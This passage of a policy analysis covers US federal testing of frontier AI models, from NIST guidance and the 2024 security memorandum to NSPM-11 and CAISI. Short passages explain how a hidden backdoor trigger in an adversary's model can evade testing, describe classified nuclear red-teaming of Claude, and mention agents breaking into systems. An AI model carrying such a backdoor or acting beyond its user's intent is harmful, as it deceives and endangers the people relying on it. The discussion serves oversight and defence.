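The usual defense of industry's role, that developers have the expertise and the models, is convincing on how to run a test. Developers know how to get the best performance out of a model and which tricks users try against its safeguards, and a guide written without them might recommend tests that don't work. The defense is less convincing on which dangers to test for, since NIST itself wrote that government agencies have sensitive information about attackers and past incidents that private organizations lack. Developers' expertise also gives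 them no special claim to decide how much danger the public should accept, yet NIST left that decision to them.

Publishing the comments would help outsiders judge how much influence companies had. For the second draft of NIST AI 800-1, people could submit comments through the government's public regulations website. For NIST AI 800-2, CAISI said it did not plan to publish the feedback, although disclosure rules might still make it public. Companies will also get another chance to influence the standards. The Consortium's first task group works on "zero drafts", which NIST gives to private standards bodies. NIST notes that those bodies will probably change the drafts further.

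### Whether anyone had to follow the guidance

The 2023 order gave its instruction to the secretary of commerce. NIST wrote the guidelines as advice for developers and testers. The statute NIST cited, the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, supports its work on voluntary standards but gives it no power to require companies to test anything.

The guidance is voluntary unless another measure makes it binding. The reporting requirement in the 2023 order came closest to doing so, but the guidance it was to rely on never got past a draft. A purchasing contract could require a vendor to follow the guidance. Insurers and certifiers might also come to expect it. The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) observed that both increasingly rely on evaluation results.

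A developer that ignores both documents faces no penalty. The Consortium's agreement does bind its members, but they have clearer duties about how they describe the Consortium than about how they test their models. NIST has warned of "appropriate action" against members who go beyond the approved public statement.

NIST can abandon a draft without anyone's signature. Trump's revocation removed one reason to finish NIST AI 800-1, but the 2024 memorandum, which stayed in force until June 2026, had also asked the AI Safety Institute for such guidance. The 2020 statute is still in force, so NIST could return to the draft without a new order.

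## Dividing the tests among agencies: the 2024 national security memorandum

NIST wrote its guidance mainly for companies testing their own models. The government also planned to run tests itself, and by 2024 several agencies were suited to do so. NIST had agreements with two leading developers, the Energy Department had nuclear weapons scientists, and the National Security Agency (NSA) had professional hackers. On October 24, 2024, Biden divided the work among them in National Security Memorandum 25, titled *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*.

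The testing assignments, in section 3.3, mostly concern "frontier AI models", which the memorandum defines as general-purpose systems "near the cutting-edge of performance" on public benchmarks or similar assessments. This definition is looser than the 2023 order's and specifies no number of parameters or operations. A loose definition was enough because companies took on no duties when their models met it.

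### Who tests for what

The memorandum made the AI Safety Institute the government's main contact for developers. The institute would lead voluntary, unclassified tests of models before release, covering hacking, biological and chemical weapons, and a model's ability to act on its own. If any agency found that a model could seriously harm public safety, the institute would tell the developer and pass on recommended fixes.

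The memorandum assigned the classified tests to other agencies. The NSA, through its AI Security Center, would test how much a model could speed up cyberattacks. The Energy Department would run both classified and unclassified tests for nuclear and radiological risk, mainly through the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the country's nuclear warheads.

Some of this work requires security clearances, including testing what models know about nuclear weapons. To tell whether a model's instructions for building a bomb would work, a tester has to know the right answer, which is secret. The test results are also sensitive because they show which public rumors are true. Testers can't send secret questions to a company's ordinary servers, so the memorandum told the Energy Department to work out the technical and legal means of moving companies' models into secure facilities.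 A developer that agreed would have to trust the government with a copy of its most valuable property.

The arrangements for chemical and biological weapons were less settled. The institute led the unclassified tests, but no single agency led the classified ones. The Energy Department, the Department of Homeland Security and the institute were to draw up a joint roadmap for the classified tests, with Homeland Security supplying information about threats and helping to interpret results. The roadmap had to include safeguards against the tests being mistaken for weapons development, a real risk because a government laboratory testing whether a model can help design a nerve agent can look to outsiders much like a weapons program.

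All agencies had to share their test results with the institute within 30 days, as far as secrecy rules allowed. They could still run their own tests on models they were considering buying, and the institute had no say in whether a model was fit for national security use.

### Ten tasks and their deadlines

The memorandum counted its deadlines in days from October 24, 2024. These are the testing tasks that had one:

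| Due | Agency | Product |
|---|---|---|
| February 21, 2025 (120 days) | NSA | Ability to run rapid classified tests of models' use in cyberattacks |
| February 21, 2025 | Energy | Ability to run rapid tests for nuclear and radiological risk |
| April 22, 2025 (180 days) | AI Safety Institute | Voluntary preliminary tests of at least two unreleased frontier models |
| April 22, 2025 | AI Safety Institute | Guidance for developers on testing and managing risks |
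| April 22, 2025 | AI Safety Institute | Benchmarks or other methods for measuring ability in science, mathematics, coding and reasoning |
| April 22, 2025 | Energy | First nuclear and radiological evaluation of a frontier model, within 30 days of receiving it |
| May 22, 2025 (210 days) | Energy, Homeland Security and the AI Safety Institute | Roadmap for classified chemical and biological tests |
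| July 21, 2025 (270 days) | AI Safety Institute | First yearly report to the president on test findings |
| July 21, 2025 | Energy | First yearly assessment for the president of nuclear and radiological findings |
| July 21, 2025 | Energy | Pilot project offering staff and facilities for classified chemical and biological tests |

The earliest of the ten deadlines fell 32 days after Trump took office on January 20, 2025. Biden's officials could start the work but had to leave it to an administration that had promised to repeal the executive order behind it.

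The wording of some tasks also made them easy to satisfy. The institute had to "pursue" tests of two models, "subject to private sector cooperation", so it could have met its deadline by asking two companies, even if both refused. The NSA had to develop its testing ability, while the Energy Department only had to "seek to develop" one. The Energy Department's 30 days for evaluating a model began when the NNSA received it, which could be before or after its public release.

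### What the agencies did

The memorandum's first visible result came within four weeks. On November 20, 2024, the institute announced a task force called Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS). According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, its first members came from the Defense Department (including the NSA), the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories, Homeland Security, and the National Institutes of Health. The institute chaired the task force, whose members would jointly develop test methods, assess risks, and conduct red-teaming.

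Section 3.3 had called for half a dozen agencies to coordinate, and a task force was a sensible way to do it, though the section had not requested one. TRAINS survived the change of administration. By May 2026 it had participants from more than ten agencies, and NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes its members as regularly giving feedback on the evaluations run by CAISI, the institute's successor. TRAINS has published little under its own name, so outsiders know more about its membership than its findings.

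The institute probably met the target of two models. NIST lists joint pre-deployment testing with the institute's British counterpart, and the two bodies published results for Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024 and OpenAI's o1 in December. But Anthropic released its model two days before Biden signed the memorandum, so at most one of those tests was a response to it. The institute's agreements with both companies also predated the memorandum, as FedScoop pointed out at the time. By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models.

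NIST published its second draft on misuse risk well before the deadline but never finalized it, so the guidance was only partly finished. NIST is still working on related questions, and a draft on evaluating uplift is open for comment until February 22, 2027, according to its website. There is no public sign that the institute recommended a set of benchmarks by April 2025.

The nuclear testing is the best documented, and it also began before the memorandum. The NNSA had been red-teaming Claude 3 Sonnet since April 2024, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment.

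When testing is classified, the testers may be unable to tell the developer what they found. Anthropic has described how it and the NNSA dealt with this problem. After about a year of red-teaming, the NNSA gave the company a list of warning signs that separate worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about power plants, medicine or policy. The NNSA had written the list at a classification level that allowed sharing. Anthropic used it to build a classifier, a program that labels conversations. It then generated hundreds of artificial test prompts so that the NNSA could check the labels without seeing customer data.

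In preliminary tests the classifier caught 94.8% of the weapons queries and raised no false alarms. It did less well on real conversations, flagging some that were only about Middle East news. Anthropic found that reviewing several flagged conversations together corrected those errors. So a secret test can lead to a safeguard companies can use, although this one took more than a year.

That doesn't mean the Energy Department met its April deadline. Spending a year on a model from early 2024 is very different from evaluating a new one within 30 days, and there is no public record of an evaluation that fast. The department's undated web page, *AI*, still describes it as leading the government's tests of frontier models for nuclear and radiological risk.

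There is no public record of the NSA's rapid cyber tests, the roadmap for chemical and biological tests, or the pilot project that was to provide facilities for them. The NSA has since renamed its center, whose web page, *Super Intelligence Security Center*, describes its work as protecting AI systems from attack and doesn't mention testing the harm models could do to others. The center may still run such tests. Horizon, an organization that places technical experts in government, cites reporting in its June 2026 overview, *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, that the center works with CAISI on evaluations.

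The yearly reports to the president were never meant for the public, so nobody outside can tell whether the agencies wrote them.

### The classified annex

According to the memorandum's public text, a classified annex covers other sensitive issues, including how to counter adversaries' use of AI. Section 6 requires agencies to report on their tasks under the annex as well, so the annex must assign some. The ten tasks in the table may therefore not be the whole testing plan. The annex might also specify which models to test first or what result should alarm the White House.

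The classified annex is unlikely to contain a duty on developers. A president can't create such a duty by order, whether secret or public, and a company would have to know about a duty before it could comply. The annex could still direct officials on how to use their existing powers over companies.

Secrecy makes the missing products hard for outsiders to interpret. The NSA may have built its cyber tests on time without disclosing them, which would be normal for the agency, or it may have dropped the task in February 2025. The public evidence fits both possibilities, and only the inspectors general or members of Congress with access to the reports could determine which happened.

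### Free to refuse

Shaw (2025), in *The National Security Memo on AI* for the Institute for Law & AI, counted more than 80 compulsory assignments to agencies in the memorandum but found no mandatory obligations on companies in its provisions on safe and trustworthy AI. The memorandum's assignments to the AI Safety Institute repeatedly use the word "voluntary".

Agencies had to follow the memorandum because the president directs them and can dismiss their heads. Like the orders described earlier, it creates no right that anyone can enforce in court, and it makes every task subject to available funding. If the Energy Department missed a deadline, only the White House could make it comply, and the White House had little reason to do so after the administration changed on January 20, 2025.

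The memorandum cites no statute that would let an agency demand a model for testing. It does cite the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which protects secret nuclear data and binds companies as well as officials. The Energy Department's yearly assessment was to recommend any steps needed to prevent the disclosure of such data. A developer that volunteered its model might therefore have learned that it had a legal problem, so a cautious lawyer would have had a reason to advise against volunteering.

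A developer would have taken on duties only by signing a document such as a testing agreement or a sales contract. The memorandum set no penalty for developers that signed nothing. A developer that submitted its model and got a bad result could still release it, because the institute could only recommend changes.

The leading companies don't seem to have refused testing often. By May 2026, NIST reported, developers frequently gave CAISI versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed, which went beyond the memorandum's requests. This is weaker evidence about developers that never signed an agreement. The plan made no provision for companies that didn't want to take part, and their models might be the ones that most needed testing.

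### Replaced in June 2026

A president could undo the memorandum with a signature. Trump didn't revoke it along with the 2023 order, and no rescission has come to light from before June 5, 2026, when he signed NSPM-11. Section 3(f) of NSPM-11, published by the White House, "rescinds and replaces" the 2024 memorandum and its associated guidance. The memorandum had lasted a little over 19 months, more than 16 of them under Trump.

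It is unclear how closely agencies followed the memorandum during those 16 months. Shaw had noted that a president could informally tell agency heads to stop carrying out parts of it without rescinding it. When CAISI announced new testing agreements in May 2026, it credited the secretary of commerce and the 2025 AI Action Plan, not the memorandum. The memorandum was still in force and had given CAISI's predecessor much the same role, but by then CAISI's role didn't depend on it. CAISI has since been renamed, and NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* still calls it industry's primary point of contact for testing.

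NSPM-11 says that earlier administrations slowed the adoption of AI through "undue bureaucracy". That criticism is fairer when applied to other parts of Biden's memorandum, which required governance boards, inventories and risk reviews for agencies' own use of AI. The tests in section 3.3 also produced paperwork, but military purchases didn't depend on them.

The testing provisions in NSPM-11 have a different purpose:

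- By October 3, 2026, the Defense Department, acting through the NSA's director, and the director of national intelligence had to submit standard methods for testing and validating AI used in national security.
- By the same date, defense, energy and intelligence officials had to form partnerships with willing companies to protect their technology from theft. These may include joint red-team exercises.
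- By September 3, White House officials had to produce a plan for computing facilities, which should include a test range for national security uses if there is money for one.

Officials testing under these provisions mostly check whether soldiers can depend on a model, while section 3.3 of the 2024 memorandum had them test what terrorists could do with one. As Horizon notes, NSPM-11 doesn't mention the Commerce Department. It also assigns nobody to test models for nuclear, chemical or biological risk, though its classified annex may contain more.

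Observers disagree about the direction of the change. The privacy group EPIC, in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), accuses NSPM-11 of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, reads NSPM-11 and the June 2 order together as more cautious than Trump's first months back in office, when caution was out of favor. But NSPM-11 calls for less testing of dangerous abilities than the 2024 memorandum did. Most of what Trump restored that week, including a larger role for the NSA, came through the June 2 order and covers only hacking.

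None of the methods due in October is known to be public, and NSPM-11 allows the agencies to keep them classified. The closest public document is guidance that NSA (2026) released on October 20 with NIST and other agencies. It sets out ten practices for handling incidents in which an AI agent that developers are training or testing does something its user didn't intend, such as breaking into another system.

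## Undoing a testing policy: what the 2025 revocation ended and what survived

Trump revoked the 2023 order on his first day back in office but left the 2024 memorandum in force for more than 16 months. The revocation ended Biden's instructions to officials under the order. By then, officials had sent out a survey, drafted a rule and published testing guidance. None of these ended automatically with the order, so someone still had to decide what to do with each.

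### Two orders, three days apart

Executive Order 14148 (Federal Register, 2025) revokes Biden's 2023 order on AI as item (ggg) in a long list of his orders and memoranda. Trump later put the total at 78 (White House, *Additional Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*). Executive Order 14148 opens by justifying the revocations with complaints about diversity programs, the border and climate policy, and it mentions AI only in the list.

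The revocation ended the instructions to the secretary of commerce to collect reports and to NIST to write red-teaming guidance. Section 3(b) directed the heads of the White House's Domestic Policy Council and National Economic Council to review all actions already taken under the revoked documents and to rescind, replace or amend them "as appropriate". Section 3(c) gave the national security adviser 45 days, until March 6, to recommend which of Biden's national security memoranda to rescind.

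On January 23 Trump signed a second order, which set up a separate process for AI. The Federal Register's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives the text of this order, Executive Order 14179. It had four steps:

1. Three White House officials had to start reviewing everything agencies had done under the 2023 order. They were the science adviser, the national security adviser, and the special adviser for AI and crypto, a new post that David Sacks held.
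2. Together with the agencies, they had to identify any action that conflicted, or might conflict, with a policy of sustaining and enhancing "America's global AI dominance".
3. The head of the responsible agency had to "suspend, revise, or rescind" each such action, or propose doing so, as far as the law allowed.
4. If that couldn't happen immediately, the agency had to grant any exemptions that the existing text permitted.

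The option to "propose" a change and the fourth step make sense mainly for final rules, which an agency generally can't cancel immediately. They applied to little in frontier-model testing because Commerce had never finished its rule.

The 2025 order gave the Office of Management and Budget 60 days, until March 24, to revise its two memoranda on using and buying AI. The office issued replacements on April 3. The order set no deadline for the rest of the review and didn't require officials to publish what they found, so it is hard to match each product of the 2023 order with a document that ended it.

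Section 2(ggg) of Executive Order 14148 revoked the 2023 order, as the notes in the U.S. Code's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119* show. People often credit the revocation to Executive Order 14179 instead, but that order already refers to the 2023 order as "revoked". Trump made this mistake himself in a December 2025 order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), and the law firm McDermott made it in *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*.

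### The administration's reasons

In Executive Order 14179, Trump justified the change of course by saying that existing policies were barriers to innovation and that AI systems should be free from "ideological bias or engineered social agendas". By December 2025 he was calling the 2023 order an "attempt to paralyze this industry".

The complaint about social agendas had a basis in the text of Biden's order. *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023), AGORA's copy of the order, lists eight guiding principles, including one on advancing equity and civil rights. But the reporting section covered biological weapons, hacking and self-replication. A president who objected only to the equity principle could have deleted it and kept the reports.

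The testing provisions required little paperwork and left companies free to release their models, so "paralyze" was a strange word for Trump to use unless he meant the licensing that critics feared would follow.

In 2024, Representative Connolly had answered the charge of overreach by pointing to Congress's inaction. Congress had still passed no testing statute when Trump revoked the order, so the revocation left no general federal duty to report on frontier models and no plan for one. McDermott calls Trump's June 2026 order a "notable evolution" in the administration's position. In it, the administration accepts the defenders' argument that the government needs to learn about some dangerous abilities early, but not that companies should be required to report them.

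### What became of each product

In practice, the reporting duty ended on January 20, 2025. Commerce had sent its only known survey a year earlier, and the draft rule for regular reports was unfinished. But the survey's legal basis survived. Commerce gets its power to send compulsory surveys from section 705 of the Defense Production Act, through Executive Order 13603, which Barack Obama signed in 2012 and Trump did not revoke. A company that still owed answers that January could not have assumed that the revocation excused it. Neither of Trump's orders required Commerce to return or destroy the answers it had, and section 705 still protected their confidentiality.

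Commerce's draft rule would have added a section numbered 702.7 to its survey regulations. As of August 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Industrial Base Surveys* ended at 702.6. No final rule or notice of withdrawal has come to light. Even without a withdrawal notice, the draft has no effect, because a proposed rule isn't binding. Commerce was almost as quiet in March 2026 when it dropped another draft, on worldwide permits for AI chip exports. Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026) reports that the Office of Management and Budget's website showed the withdrawal but gave no details.

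NIST's red-teaming guidance was also an unfinished draft, so NIST could drop it without formal action. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, had concluded in 2024 that a different NIST draft was not a rule, because NIST was still seeking comments and the draft did not change anyone's rights. NIST had finished two other documents that the 2023 order requested, one on managing the risks of generative AI and one on developing it securely, and Trump's two orders did not withdraw them.

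NIST's testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI outlasted the revoked order. Neither of Trump's orders mentions them, so ending them would have required a separate decision by NIST or one of the companies. Both sides had reasons to continue. NIST got early access to models, while the developers got help from government specialists and probably hoped to make compulsory tests less likely.

The AI Safety Institute survived for a similar reason. The 2023 order did not create it. Commerce had set it up inside NIST, so revoking the order did not abolish it. Commerce could still have closed the institute itself, but kept it because the new administration found a use for it. In June 2025, Commerce renamed it CAISI.

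The revocation removed the legal basis for the White House AI Council, which the 2023 order had created. The order had also required agencies to appoint chief AI officers. The budget office's April 2025 memorandum kept those posts, but the officers oversee their agencies' own use of AI rather than tests of frontier models. Elizabeth Kelly, the AI Safety Institute's first director, left in February 2025. Losing experienced staff can make a testing body worse at testing even if it keeps its budget and agreements.

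An executive order can outlast the president who signed it if the next president has no reason to revoke it quickly. Biden signed another AI order, on data centers and other infrastructure, six days before leaving office. Trump left it in force until July 23, 2025, when he revoked it in his own order on the same subject.

### How hard each instrument is to reverse

| Instrument | Who can end it | What that requires | Usual time |
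|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order | The president | A signature | Same day |
| Draft rule | The agency | A decision not to finish it | Same day |
| Final rule | The agency | A new rule, usually after a proposal and public comments | Months or years |
| Recent final rule | Congress and the president | A simple majority in each house and a signature, within a limited period | Weeks or months |
| Voluntary agreement | Usually either side | Whatever notice the agreement requires | Days or weeks |
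| Federal contract | Usually the government | Notice, and often payment for work already done | Days or weeks |
| Statute | Congress and the president | A new law, which usually needs 60 votes in the Senate to end debate | Often years, unless the statute expires |

A contract is a poor way to protect a testing policy from a new president, because the government can end most contracts for its own convenience. A company can't simply walk away from one, though, so a contract can still bind the company until the government ends it.

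An agency usually repeals a final rule through notice and comment, the same process it used to issue the rule. It has to respond to the important comments and give its reasons, and a court can overturn the repeal if the reasons are inadequate. On those grounds, the Supreme Court in 1983 overturned the Reagan administration's repeal of a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars. In some cases, such as emergencies and foreign affairs, an agency is exempt from notice and comment and can issue an "interim final rule", which takes effect before the agency collects comments.

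The Bureau of Industry and Security's *U.S. Industrial Base Surveys Pursuant to the Defense Production Act of 1950* (2015) set out how the bureau conducts its compulsory surveys and keeps answers confidential, and what penalties apply. Those regulations have remained in place through three changes of president because nobody in power has objected to them.

### Whether a finished rule would have survived

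The comment period on Commerce's reporting rule ended 101 days before Trump's inauguration. Commerce could have issued a final version in that time, for example in December 2024.

Revoking the 2023 order would not have repealed the rule. Commerce's draft (Federal Register, 2024) cited the Defense Production Act, Obama's 2012 order and the 2023 order as its authorities. The first two would have remained in force after January 20. A company could have argued that the rule had lost its purpose, but that is a weaker argument than that Commerce lacked the power to issue it.

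The administration could still have stopped the rule from working, as it did with another rule from Biden's last days. On January 15, 2025, Commerce published the AI Diffusion Rule, which required licenses to export advanced chips and the weights of the most advanced models. Companies had to start complying on May 15, but two days earlier the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) announced that enforcement staff had been told not to enforce it. The under secretary in charge, Jeffery Kessler, called Biden's AI policies "ill-conceived and counterproductive".

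Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, asked GAO whether this press release was itself a rule that Commerce should have submitted to Congress. Commerce replied that it had only begun the process of repeal and told the public how it would use its discretion. In *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), published that May, GAO agreed that the planned repeal was not yet final, but found that the blanket refusal to enforce was final and counted as a rule because it removed companies' obligations in practice. GAO contrasted this refusal with a 12-month grace period for student borrowers, during which payments had remained due. Warren had the decision printed in the Congressional Record (2026).

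The Diffusion Rule had therefore been law all along. The law firm Pillsbury warned that companies had no legally valid exemption from it. Federal prosecutors usually have at least five years to bring charges, so a company that relied on the press release took a small risk that a later administration would enforce the rule against it.

But GAO can't make an agency enforce a rule, and Commerce did not start enforcing the Diffusion Rule. Twenty-two months after issuing it, Commerce repealed it on November 19, 2026, through the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule that acknowledges the old one "has never been enforced". The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that the repeal took effect on the day of publication.

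A reporting rule would have been even easier to neutralize, because the draft required companies to report test results only in answer to the bureau's questions. The draft said the bureau "will" send questions, but if it had sent none, few companies would have sued to make it do so.

Congress could also have removed the rule under the Congressional Review Act of 1996, which requires agencies to send new rules to both houses and to GAO before they take effect. According to American Action Forum, a policy research group, the Senate can vote to strike a rule for a limited period without the 60 votes normally needed to overcome a filibuster. When a rule arrives late in one Congress, the next Congress gets a new period in which to act. In 2025 that period covered rules issued since August 2024, so it would have covered a reporting rule finished in December 2024.

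Congress might not have used this power against a paperwork rule that would have applied to at most 15 companies. It used the power more than ten times in 2025, but not against the Diffusion Rule, which was a much bigger rule.

The same statute is little help to people who want to save a rule. After the Environmental Protection Agency canceled stricter limits on power-plant emissions, Democrats forced a Senate vote on reversing the cancellation and lost 46 to 53, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Rejects Effort to Restore Biden Power Plant Emission Rule* (2026). Even if both houses had approved the reversal, it would have needed Trump's signature or a veto override.

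A finished reporting rule would therefore probably have stayed in the regulations for a while, but it would have produced few reports after January 2025. A later administration could have started enforcing it again if nobody had repealed it by then. But Congress could also have struck it down, and Commerce could not then have issued another rule in "substantially the same form" unless a new law allowed it. Because Commerce never finished its rule, a future secretary can still propose the same one.

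## Giving the job to CAISI: the 2025 AI Action Plan

After Trump revoked the 2023 order, the AI Safety Institute still had staff and testing agreements with two leading developers, but nobody outside the administration knew what its role would be. In June 2025, Trump's officials renamed the institute and gave it a new list of tasks. In July, they put it in charge of the frontier-model tests recommended in *America's AI Action Plan*.

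### The renaming of June 2025

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced on June 3, 2025, that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". The Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) lists six tasks for CAISI:

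- write guidelines on the security of AI systems and help industry develop voluntary standards
- sign voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified tests for national security risks
- compare the abilities of American and adversaries' systems and follow the international competition
- look for security flaws, hidden malicious behavior and foreign influence in adversaries' systems
- develop and run tests with the defense, energy, homeland security and intelligence agencies
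- represent American interests abroad, including against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments

In its 2024 strategy, the institute described its mission as defining and advancing the science of AI safety. Lutnick's statement uses the word "safety" only in the institute's old name. Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) describes a shift from studying the risks of AI and offering guidance on reducing them to focusing more on the potential of commercial systems.

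The testing work changed less than the language, and most of it matched what the 2024 memorandum had assigned. But the memorandum had also covered a model's ability to act on its own, which Lutnick left out of his examples. He introduced them with "such as", so CAISI could still test for that ability. The omission looks worse after 2026, when reports of out-of-control AI agents increased.

The duty to protect American companies from foreign regulation was new. It fits badly with testing because an agency that defends American developers abroad has a reason to want their models to do well in its tests.

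Carvao (2025), in an opinion article listed by Harvard's Kennedy School, saw the renaming as a turn from long-term risk and public accountability toward speed and competitiveness. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, reported the opposite view from Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, which said the core mission continued under a new name. The group was more accurate about what CAISI tests, but Carvao was more accurate about why it tests, and the reason matters whenever a bad result would embarrass an American company.

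### A list of recommendations

Trump had asked for the AI Action Plan in Executive Order 14179, and the White House published it on July 23, 2025. It contains more than 90 recommendations and names a lead agency for most of them.

The White House addressed the testing recommendations to agencies, so AGORA, a database of AI policies, classifies the plan as applying mainly to government. AGORA also labels the plan "enacted", which could mislead readers because Congress never voted on it. The testing recommendations cite no statute that would let CAISI demand a model, and they provide no funding, which only Congress can do.

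A recommendation becomes a duty on a company only through some further act, such as an order followed by a contract. Trump signed such an order the same day for another part of the plan, on "woke AI" in government purchasing. He signed no comparable order on frontier testing until June 2026, and that one was voluntary. Bullock (2025), in *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*, praised the section on national security tests but warned that the plan's value would depend on later orders and agency action.

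A developer that refuses to work with CAISI faces no penalty under the plan. An agency that ignores a recommendation answers only to the president. The White House could abandon the plan without signing anything, by no longer asking agencies about it.

### What agencies had done by late 2026

**Testing frontier models with their developers.** The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) asks CAISI to lead these tests, with help from agencies that have expertise in cyberattacks and weapons. The reasoning is that America leads in AI, so dangers found in American models show what adversaries will soon have. CAISI has produced more results here than on the plan's other assignments, completing more than 40 evaluations by May 2026 and signing agreements with more developers. This work began before the plan, so the plan deserves credit mainly for telling CAISI to continue it.

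The plan directed CAISI to look for vulnerabilities, backdoors and "malign foreign influence" in adversaries' AI systems. CAISI evaluated models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in September 2025 and, according to NIST, DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. It has since assessed GLM-5.2, which another Chinese company, Z.ai, released in June 2026.

This is the easiest of the plan's testing tasks to start, because these companies publish their weights and CAISI can download them without anyone's permission. Finding a backdoor is much harder. A backdoor is behavior that appears only when the input contains a secret trigger, such as an odd phrase. Testers who don't know the trigger can run thousands of prompts without seeing anything wrong, so a clean result is weak evidence that a model is safe to use in a power station.

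The White House asked NIST, CAISI and the defense, energy and intelligence agencies to prioritize hiring leading AI researchers. No official count of CAISI's staff from before or after the plan has come to light, so outsiders can't measure its hiring progress, though the center's trouble keeping a director is a bad sign.

The plan called for CAISI to build national security evaluations with security agencies and research institutions, and to keep them up to date. Tests need updating because they stop being useful once every new model passes them. TRAINS, the interagency task force set up in 2024, gave CAISI a way to do this work. The best public product so far is the draft on evaluating uplift, with comments due 19 months after the plan came out.

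**Biosecurity.** Most of this part concerns companies that make DNA to order. The White House wanted federally funded laboratories to buy only from suppliers that screen both sequences and customers. This is a sensible second line of defense, because a novice with perfect instructions from a chatbot still needs the DNA. CAISI's job was again to build and maintain evaluations. By late 2026 it had the uplift draft, and NIST was restarting the Consortium's group on chemical and biological security, but neither amounted to a finished test.

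The plan's **evaluation ecosystem** covers guidelines, measurement research and places to run tests, mostly for ordinary uses of AI. According to IAPP's *White House unveils AI Action Plan*, agencies would get guidelines for evaluating their own AI, and the NIST Consortium would meet to establish new measurements. NIST's drafts on benchmarks and on custom evaluations partly meet the request for guidelines. NIST did not expect the Consortium's work to resume in earnest until more than a year after the plan.

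NIST also opened a testbed in July 2026. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reports that it grades models on exclusive data. Keeping the data private helps because a model that saw the questions in training can score well without having the skill. The first phase covers quantum science, genomics and public safety, according to *NIST Launches New Testbed Program to Evaluate AI Model Performance* (Bennet, 2026). Researchers can use the testbed to learn how well a model works, which is separate from how much harm it could do.

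To prepare for cases where testing fails, the plan also assigned NIST and CAISI to work with industry to get cyber incident response teams ready for AI. This included what Cybersecurity Dive lists as "fly-away kits", the equipment a team takes to the scene. *AI Incident Management*, a set of NIST slides by Raunak and Cihon (2026), is subtitled "Sketching the Problem Space", which suggests that the work was still at an early stage ten months later. The guidance on incidents involving AI agents followed in October.

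### Whether CAISI could do the job

CAISI gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News. If an evaluator costs $250,000 a year with overhead, $10 million would pay for 40 evaluators and leave nothing for computing. It is also about a seventh of Heim and Koessler's optimistic estimate of the computing cost of a single training run at the 2023 order's threshold.

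The figure somewhat understates CAISI's resources, because developers give it access to their models and the other agencies in TRAINS pay their own specialists. CAISI has completed an impressive number of evaluations for this budget. But the plan and Lutnick's list also assign it to write guidelines, track Chinese AI, help with standards and represent the country abroad, all from the same $10 million.

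Leadership has been a bigger problem than money. In April 2026, 14 months after the institute's first director left, the administration hired a director and fired them within days (ABC News). The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, then became acting head (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). CAISI still had no permanent director in November, and Raman was also running the rest of NIST.

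It also became less clear whom CAISI worked for. In April 2026 Lutnick invited Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, to help manage it. In October the administration was planning to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House to report to Kratsios and Cairncross, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relays a report by The Information. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with Commerce. A month later two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

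Critics quoted by ABC News worry that the White House could alter or mute findings in deference to the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could raise CAISI's profile and perhaps its funding. The center had already stopped publishing reports on model capabilities, so outsiders would find it hard to tell whether anyone had softened a result. The administration instructed it to stop, according to Hsiao (2026) in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*.

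CAISI also depends on the Energy Department and the NSA for classified expertise, and the June 2026 order assigned security agencies to benchmark models' cyber abilities. That makes sense for the most sensitive work, but it takes away part of the task CAISI had the most practice doing.

CAISI was therefore able to test models from a few willing developers. But it was much too small and unsettled to do all of its work under the plan, let alone keep testing every frontier model as releases sped up.

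### Whether Congress should make it permanent

No statute establishes CAISI, so Lutnick needed no new law to restructure it in 2025 (House Science Committee, 2026), and a later secretary could close it. It has no legal independence, although news reports sometimes call it an independent division of Commerce.

By October 12, 2026, the center's name had changed again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Trump's "Super Intelligence" order of September 29 applies to agencies' websites, reports and other documents in general, "to the maximum extent permitted by law", and does not change statutes, according to Dickey's *AI by any other name?*. None of the published accounts of the order's terms mentions CAISI. The order very likely prompted the name change but did not make it directly.

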